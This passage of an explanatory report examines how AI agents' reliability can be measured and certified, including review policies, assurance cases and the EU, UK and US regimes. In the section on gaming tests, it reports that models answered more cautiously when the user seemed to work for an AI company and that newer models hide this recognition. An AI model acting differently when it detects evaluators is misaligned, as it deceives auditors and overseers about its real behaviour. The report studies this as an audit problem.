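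Mansouri and Arai looked for such cases in public data. They tested eight image classifiers by grouping images according to the predicted label, whether it was correct, and the classifier's confidence. They asked whether the classifier would also be right on noisy, blurred, shifted and partly covered versions of each image. In a median of 22.7% of cases, the results on clean images didn't determine the answer.

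Their other data come mainly from chemistry and materials science. In one experiment, the evidence was seven toxicity tests of a compound, and the decision depended on an eighth. Following the majority among compounds with the same seven results gave the wrong decision for 1.19% of compounds. The alternative was to decide immediately only if at least 50 earlier compounds with the same results had all agreed, and otherwise to run the eighth test. This reduced wrong decisions to 0.027%, but it settled only 0.66% of compounds without the extra test. Mansouri and Arai calculate that the extra testing is worthwhile only if each test costs less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. In a materials experiment, where the original evidence led to wrong decisions 20.3% of the time, the limit was 20.7%.

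The condition, taken literally, is too strict for any test that uses a sample. An agent that is 98% reliable has a small chance of passing 299 trials in a row, so a run without failures can't completely distinguish it from an agent that meets a 99% requirement. A certifier has to accept some stated risk of error, and Mansouri and Arai offer a looser version of the condition that tolerates a limited loss. The strict version is still useful before a test begins. If the tester can describe two systems that would get the same results but should receive different decisions, the test needs another measurement.

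### How human review changes the decision

Companies often have people check some of an agent's work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, therefore measures the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together. Its framework looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a requirement, then tests that policy on new cases.

The researchers tested the policy on 750 audits of patient records with 16 AI systems. In one audit, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each audit, the system searches the record, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. The policy accepts the verdict if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to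 test it.

If the policy accepts a share c of cases, the agent is right on a share a of those, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the overall reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers assumed that h is 90% and set a requirement of 76%:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% | 10.9% |
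| Reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% | 76.2% |
| 95% lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% | 72.5% |
| Qualifies at 76% | Yes | Yes | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5 needs about a quarter less review because its confidence better predicts its mistakes. GLM-5.2 is more accurate than either, and its estimated reliability exceeds the requirement, but it fails because the lower bound on its reliability does not. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't make it pass, since they would see only about one case in nine.

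Comparing systems at a single reliability requirement can mislead, because a system that states only a few distinct confidence levels has few possible thresholds for sending cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had to send 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, even though the two were equally accurate on the first half of the cases and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than required.

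The weakest part of the experiment is the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which nobody measured. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how accurate reviewers must be for a system to qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. Reviewers receive the cases in which the agent was least confident, which may also be the hardest. If they approved whatever the agent had written, reliability would fall to the agent's own accuracy, below the requirement. The 90% assumption also means that no policy can exceed 90% reliability, and that at a requirement of 85% every system has to send more than 90% of cases to review.

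The shop can do the same calculation for its refund agent. Suppose it requires 98% of requests to be handled correctly, and has staff handle all reworded requests and all requests made during a tool failure, which together make up a fifth of the total. If the agent gets 98% of the remaining requests right and staff get 99% of theirs right, the overall rate is 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 99% = 98.2%. The plan meets the requirement as long as staff are right at least 98% of the time. The shop must also be able to identify which requests to send to staff. Software can easily detect a broken tool, but it may not recognise an unusually worded message.

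The shop can redo the calculation from the same test records if it later changes its requirement or its estimate of staff accuracy, but it has to run the test again if it changes the agent.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out in writing why people should believe a claim about a system, so that others can examine the reasoning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its three parts. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument uses the evidence to support small claims, then uses those claims to support larger ones, up to a single top claim.

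For the shop, the top claim might be that version 4.2 of its agent pays the wrong amount on no more than one request in a thousand, for refunds under £500 in English. Clean results from 2,995 requests would support this rate, and each premise behind the test would become a claim with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test requests resemble real demand | The shop drew them at random from last month's records |
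| The grader recognises wrong payments | Staff planted errors and counted how many it caught |
| The agent in use is the one tested | The release software blocks any version without a test record |
| Next month will be like last month | The shop monitors the mix of requests and stops relying on the test if the mix shifts |

Bloomfield and Rushby call one failure in a thousand "weak" assurance. They think testing alone might support such a rate, but stress that its premises are hard to satisfy. For much lower rates, the assessor also needs confidence from examining how the system works. If that examination makes the assessor 95% confident that the system has no faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. Without that confidence, they give only an even chance of another n. A manufacturer could therefore test for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours of use, then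 use the record from those hours to support the next period.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it acceptable if the risk is already tolerable at the start. They think nobody currently understands the inside of a machine-learning system well enough to be confident that it meets this condition. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler components that engineers can verify, such as the program that blocks overpayments. This works less well when the safeguard has to interpret the world. A program can compare a refund with the original price, but it would need AI to judge from a photograph whether the goods arrived damaged.

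Writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. Boeing could have written an assurance case for the 737 MAX that cited its simulator tests as evidence of how quickly pilots would respond. But with the assumption written down, an assessor looking for defeaters might have asked whether the simulator reproduced a real sensor failure. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Bloomfield and Rushby's method encourages the search for defeaters by having people write counter-claims and even whole counter-cases.

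### The Agent Reliability Profile

Assurance cases can take any form, so it is hard to compare one company's with another's. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for agents in financial firms. The draft comes from several universities and companies and from MLCommons, which also runs AILuminate. The document contains more than measurements. It starts from a claim that one deployed agent works reliably within four limits: how much it does without a person, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

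One of their examples is an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read case data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, contact a customer or file a report with the authorities. It handles only two patterns of suspicious activity in retail banking, and an analyst must approve every decision.

Each part of the claim can be tested. For instance, the claim of human approval fails if the records show that analysts accept every recommendation without reading it. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often analysts edit or reject a recommendation. They also suggest occasionally inserting wrong recommendations that are blocked from taking effect, and counting how many the analysts catch. This would help supply the figure for reviewers that Chatrath and colleagues had to assume.

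The Profile also sets "floors", conditions the agent has to meet however well it does on average. The money-laundering agent must not attempt a prohibited action or invent a fact in a report. If it fails either floor, nobody can issue the Profile.

There are three levels of assurance:

| Level | What happens | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | The institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent | The institution |
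| 2. Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | The institution |
| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests | The assessor |

The institution can reach a different level for each of the four limits, but its overall level is the lowest of these levels. Good evidence about the agent's permissions therefore can't make up for weak evidence about human approval. Only the third level resembles certification, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled what would qualify an assessor.

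In both worked examples, the Profile expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially. Each Profile lists the changes that cancel it or require a partial retest. Adding a new type of action or removing an important control would normally cancel it.

These rules supply several of the missing premises, but they don't provide enough data on rare failures. An agent that attempts no prohibited action in 26 independent cases passes the floor, but it might attempt one in as many as 10.9% of cases. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many times to repeat a test, how to keep a benchmark trustworthy when agents can recognise it, and which measures best predict real incidents. They write that the next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments and see whether the Profiles affect decisions.

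### Measure first, or certify narrow claims now

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the classical definition of reliability to AI agents, because it requires a definition of failure, a demand distribution and a bounded set of conditions, and they consider all three unclear for agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Its conditions shift as the surrounding software, data and users change. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring behaviour now and developing formal claims in parallel, pointing out that software engineers counted defects before they had mature theories of reliability.

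Hsu and colleagues use the Princeton measures without discussing this argument, but their proposal is in effect a reply to it. A bank may be able to define these terms for one agent doing one job, even if nobody can define them for agents in general. MLCommons (2025) had already moved in this direction with a prototype "maturity ladder" that sets reliability thresholds for one task at a time.

For the money-laundering agent, the reply works well where failure means breaking a rule about actions, because the records show whether the agent tried to close a case. It works less well for the quality of the agent's recommendations. The example doesn't specify how many must be right, and someone still has to judge whether a report contains an invented fact.

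Naming a setting establishes which kinds of case are in scope but not how common each kind is. A bank can estimate this by drawing a random sample from its past alerts. The sample will go out of date as criminals change their methods, which is one reason for a short expiry period. Expiry also limits how far the agent's conditions can drift, although Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk remains between checks.

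The reply fails for agents without a settled job. Hsu and colleagues concede this for platforms on which a bank's employees build their own agents. They say a single Profile for such a platform would be too broad to mean anything, and they propose a separate kind of claim that covers only what the agents can do and which data they can reach, not how well they do their work.

A company can also narrow a claim to leave out an agent's weaknesses, as the shop's certifier did with tool failures. Such a claim protects people only if something stops the agent when a request falls outside the claim's limits. Hsu and colleagues therefore want tests of whether an agent recognises such requests and then refuses, stops or asks for help.

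The case for certifying narrow claims now is strongest for repetitive work with good records and a short list of forbidden actions. A bank with such work has no reason to wait for a general theory of agent failure. It should state the result as a failure rate with a confidence bound, as Chatrath and colleagues do, because a statement that no control failed under the tested conditions could rest on ten cases or ten thousand. It also needs measurements like Princeton's before it sets the limits of the claim. For example, if rewording an alert changes the agent's recommendation, the bank must either include reworded alerts in the certification test or keep them from the agent.

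## How regulators use measurement and certification

A regulator deciding whether a company may sell a product needs a yes or no against a fixed rule. A regulator watching for new dangers needs measurements, often before anyone knows what the rule should be. Characterisation and certification therefore suit different regulatory tasks:

| Task | What the regulator needs | Activity that suits it |
|---|---|---|
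| Disclosure | Figures that buyers and researchers can compare | Characterisation |
| Early warning | Signs that systems have gained a new ability or weakness | Characterisation |
| Setting standards | Evidence of what current systems can achieve and where they fail | Characterisation |
| Supervision | Signs that a system or company is getting worse | Repeated characterisation |
| Market entry | A decision on whether a system meets the rule | Certification |
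| Public procurement | A way to rule out unsuitable bids without testing each one | Certification |
| Allocating responsibility | A named body that answers for the decision | Certification |

A regulator can't set a sensible reliability standard without measuring how well existing systems perform. If the refund agents on the market succeed on 90% to 97% of requests, requiring a 99% success rate would ban them all, and requiring 90% would change nothing.

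In procurement, a certificate saves buyers from repeating each other's work. Suppose 200 local councils want the same agent to refund parking fees. If each ran its own 299-trial test, they would pay for 59,800 trials in total. A single certifier could run 299 trials for all of them, but only if the councils receive similar requests. A certificate also records who decided that the agent was good enough. Without one, the developer, the council and the staff who check the payments can all blame each other for a wrong refund.

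Governments don't follow this match closely. Several use audits of companies where the table suggests measuring systems, and the European Union lets most companies assess their own products before selling them.

### Government testers who don't certify

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or chemical weapons. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* (2024) that these tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model's safety. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that it considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system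 is safe.

These tests look for what a model can do at its best. If a tester gets a model to carry out a simulated cyber-attack, the test shows that the model can do it. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model can't, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt, and a determined attacker could later retrain the model or connect it to better tools. The institute said it was still far from drawing out everything that such an attacker could. Its tests can therefore show a model's minimum level of ability, but a safety certificate would need to show the maximum.

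Tests of this kind work better as an early warning. The institute described three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- If the results are worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks looking for stronger ways to draw out the ability.
- If those results are worrying too, experts attack the model for several weeks, and researchers may measure how much it helps people with a harmful task.

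The weakness is that a model wrongly cleared by the automated tests may never reach the specialists. If the automated tests flagged 80% of dangerous models and the specialists recognised 90% of those, the institute would catch only 72% overall. The institute calls it an open question how well results from one tier predict results from the next.

It also planned to define in advance which results would mean that a model had crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. This resembles certification in that the requirement is set before the test. But the threshold would be used to decide when to act, and a model that stayed below it would not be declared safe.

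The institute's 2024 position concerns the general safety of frontier models, so it is not an argument against certifying narrow claims, such as the claim that a payment program never refunds more than the original price.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 it made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to EY, a consultancy. A later executive order made this kind of review a formal option. Early access lets the government learn what a model can do before the public has it, which helps with early warning and setting standards. But the voluntary agreements don't give CAISI the power to grant or refuse a licence.

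### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

CAISI also works on how others should measure AI. NIST AI 800-2, published as a draft, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The practices cover three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. They are mainly for measuring what models can do, but according to the draft, many also apply to properties such as robustness.

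In March 2026 a group of Princeton researchers asked NIST to add reliability, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They pointed out that NIST's own framework for managing AI risk already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and defines reliability much as the IEC does. They recommended that testers repeat tasks, vary the conditions and ask for confidence ratings, as in the Princeton experiment. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted testers to:

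- report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, as well as the average;
- publish records of what the agent did, so that others can look for broken rules;
- say whether a result supports using the agent alone or only with a person checking its work.

The comment also warns that errors in an answer key distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. If an agent is certain of a correct answer and the key marks it wrong, the agent looks overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

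Most of this would be good practice whichever measures of reliability prove best. For example, publishing results for each task and each run lets other people calculate their own measures later. There is less reason to build the Princeton scores into official guidance now, because nobody has shown that they predict failures in use, and developers would start improving the scores before anyone knew whether they mattered.

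The researchers also suggest that reliability thresholds could inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft systems. NIST's guidance could supply the test method, but a regulator or buyer would still have to choose the thresholds.

### The EU: a declared figure and a self-assessment

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses both measurement and conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the system's developer, must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*).

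Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it doesn't set a minimum. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies.

Until such methods exist, a buyer may learn very little from a declared accuracy figure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and 100 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about 900 people, or 90%. Another program accepts 80 of the suitable applicants and 120 unsuitable ones, so it is right about 860 people, or 86%. The first program's developer could declare the higher accuracy, even though the program is useless for hiring. An employer would need to know what share of the suitable applicants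 each program accepts, and what share of the unsuitable ones.

The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. In seven of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and law enforcement, the provider does the assessment itself under the European Commission's *Article 43*, without a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority). *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to check that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the AI system meets the requirements, and that its development process matches that documentation.

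ISO/IEC calls the outcome a declaration rather than a certification, because the provider vouches for its own system. The provider then puts the CE mark on the product. An employer who sees that mark on a recruitment program could easily assume that someone independent had tested it. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark.

In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, the provider can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A notified body, too, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, though it can ask for more evidence or run tests itself. For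 AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the assessment follows the procedure for that product.

A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the system as meeting the matching legal requirement unless they have evidence that it doesn't. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes how late these standards are. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act in May 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

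| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which the Commission requested standards, including accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. By October 2026 the standards bodies had finished one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The responsible committee has published 18 documents and is developing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, but most of the published ones don't carry the presumption of conformity.

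A provider can follow an agreed standard for managing its AI work, but no harmonised standard yet covers how to measure a system's accuracy or how much accuracy is enough. It makes sense that quality management came first, because much the same procedures suit a company that makes recruitment software and one that makes software for a water supply, while the two need quite different measures and limits. But assessing those procedures reveals less about how often a system fails than any other part of the assessment.

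For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents, the Commission hasn't requested any standards. It refers developers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

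1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the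 accord morally binding and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

The auditor's conclusion will cover a company's controls, but not how often a model gives wrong answers or exceeds its permissions. It might not even cover how well the controls perform, because an auditor can check that a control is "working" in two ways. One is to inspect the records and confirm that a monitoring program ran every day and that staff read its alerts. The other is to plant simulated incidents and count how many the program catches. If it catches all 59 incidents in a random sample, the zero-failure bound supports a detection rate of at least 95% for incidents of that kind. The second method is much more useful because it measures the reliability of the control itself.

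The accord leaves that choice to the companies and their auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that it also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She concludes that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but her description of the gap is accurate.

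### State laws and bank supervision

Three states have gone further than the accord, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026). The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access to evidence and on keeping and publishing results |
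| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license auditors and recommend a law |

Illinois also requires each developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report on new models before deploying them. The coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. Such an audit again assesses the company, so a developer could follow its published framework exactly and still release an unreliable model if the framework doesn't cover reliability.

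The Illinois law at least requires an audit every year. California's register will make it possible to identify and exclude bad auditors, but registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. Its value as evidence of competence will depend on what the state requires of auditors before they can join.

The coalition compares these auditors with accounting firms, which risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But fear for its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts. Accountants also have detailed rules on what accounts must contain, and AI auditors have nothing similar for a model.

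US bank supervisors rely less on outside auditors. They generally examine how each bank tests and controls the models it uses, rather than approving individual models. Their April 2026 guidance on this subject, SR 26-2, doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank with a language-model agent that investigates money-laundering alerts can't use it to work out what evidence would satisfy its supervisors. The Agent Reliability Profile, described earlier, is one proposal for what that evidence could be.

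### Whether to certify early

Supporters of early certification can cite the EU's difficulties with the word "appropriate". If a rule requires 99% on a specified test, developers know what to build and inspectors know what to check. Under a vaguer rule, neither can be sure until a court or regulator rules on a case, which may happen only after someone has been harmed.

Certification also rewards careful developers. If buyers can't tell a well-tested agent from a badly tested one, the company that paid for the testing can't charge more for its agent. Requiring certification creates paying customers for tests, and without those customers, testing methods may take much longer to mature. Desai notes that auditors of company accounts, cybersecurity and privacy spent decades developing their rules on competence and independence. They did much of that work while already selling audits.

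Public trust is a weaker argument for certification. Most people can't examine an AI system themselves, so a certificate could help them decide which systems to use. But trusting a certificate benefits them only if it is accurate. A misleading one can leave them worse off than having no certificate, because they may stop checking.

Desai describes how an assessment can mislead customers without anyone lying. A developer hires a firm to assess its safety controls, and they agree on a narrow scope. The firm does its tests and writes a favourable report, which customers take as approval of the whole system. The damage is greater if the firm also helped design the controls, or if the developer can press the firm to soften a finding.

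Tests can also be gamed, and a model can defeat one even if its developer doesn't try to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

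A model may behave better for an auditor who appears to be an insider than it does for customers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors therefore need both records of use and tests designed to find new faults.

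Having the audited company pay the auditor may do the most damage, because it affects how thoroughly the auditor looks for problems. A developer can also hire several auditors and publish only the best result. If a weak system has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent audits, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one. Competition on price makes this worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a credible market for audits protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

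On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they find. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to staff, since an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done. But he and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expect evaluators who share an office and socialise with employees to become reluctant to criticise them.

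Anthropic would also keep the right to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are just unfavourable. Chiodo thinks this defeats the purpose. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a published report shouldn't explain how to break into a company's systems. A regulator could reduce the risk of abuse by receiving the full report and letting the auditor state publicly when it disagrees with a redaction.

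These objections are strongest against a certificate that a frontier model is generally safe, which no existing test could support. They are weaker against a narrow certificate with a measurable requirement, such as the one for the councils' parking refunds, because another assessor can repeat the test and expose a false result. Audits of company procedures fall in between. They are worth requiring now, provided the auditors state plainly in their report that nobody has certified the model.

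### Making certificates more trustworthy

Under **accreditation**, a separate body checks that auditors are competent and impartial. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of each auditor's work. She also warns against making the process too expensive for smaller developers to take part. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which few firms could supply.

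The UK government chose to start with the people who assess AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, plans a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards a recognised profession. This work can begin before anyone agrees how to test a particular kind of system. But skilled auditors still need requirements to audit against, which accreditation alone can't provide.

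Good experimental evidence from pollution auditing supports **independent funding** of auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

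The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI, because checking a company's controls requires access to its systems, whereas anyone with the right instrument can check a chimney. Even so, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer, choose the auditors itself and send a second team to repeat a sample of the work. Insurers could also provide money, as with the IIHS study of Waymo, because they have a direct interest in knowing how often cars crash.

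How long a certificate lasts should depend on how quickly what it covers changes. An annual audit, as in Illinois, is reasonable for a company's procedures, but a certificate for an agent should expire at each update unless the certifier has approved a retesting plan like the FDA's.

**Staged permission** lets a regulator allow a little use, examine the record and then allow more. The regulator can use the record to decide how large the next stage should be. Suppose a council's agent completes 299 refunds without a harmful error while staff check every one. This record supports a harmful-error rate of no more than 1%, so a regulator that next allows 1,000 unchecked refunds should be prepared for about ten harmful errors. After 2,995 refunds without a harmful error, the limit falls to 0.1%, and the regulator should be prepared for about one in the same 1,000 unchecked refunds.

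A regulator can also move a system back a stage, as California did when it left Cruise free to test with a safety driver.

Granting permission in stages works when early failures do little harm and the regulator can withdraw the permission, as with an AI system that decides parking refunds. It does not work for releasing the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon. An early failure could do serious harm, and anyone who has downloaded the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, can keep using the model after the regulator withdraws permission.
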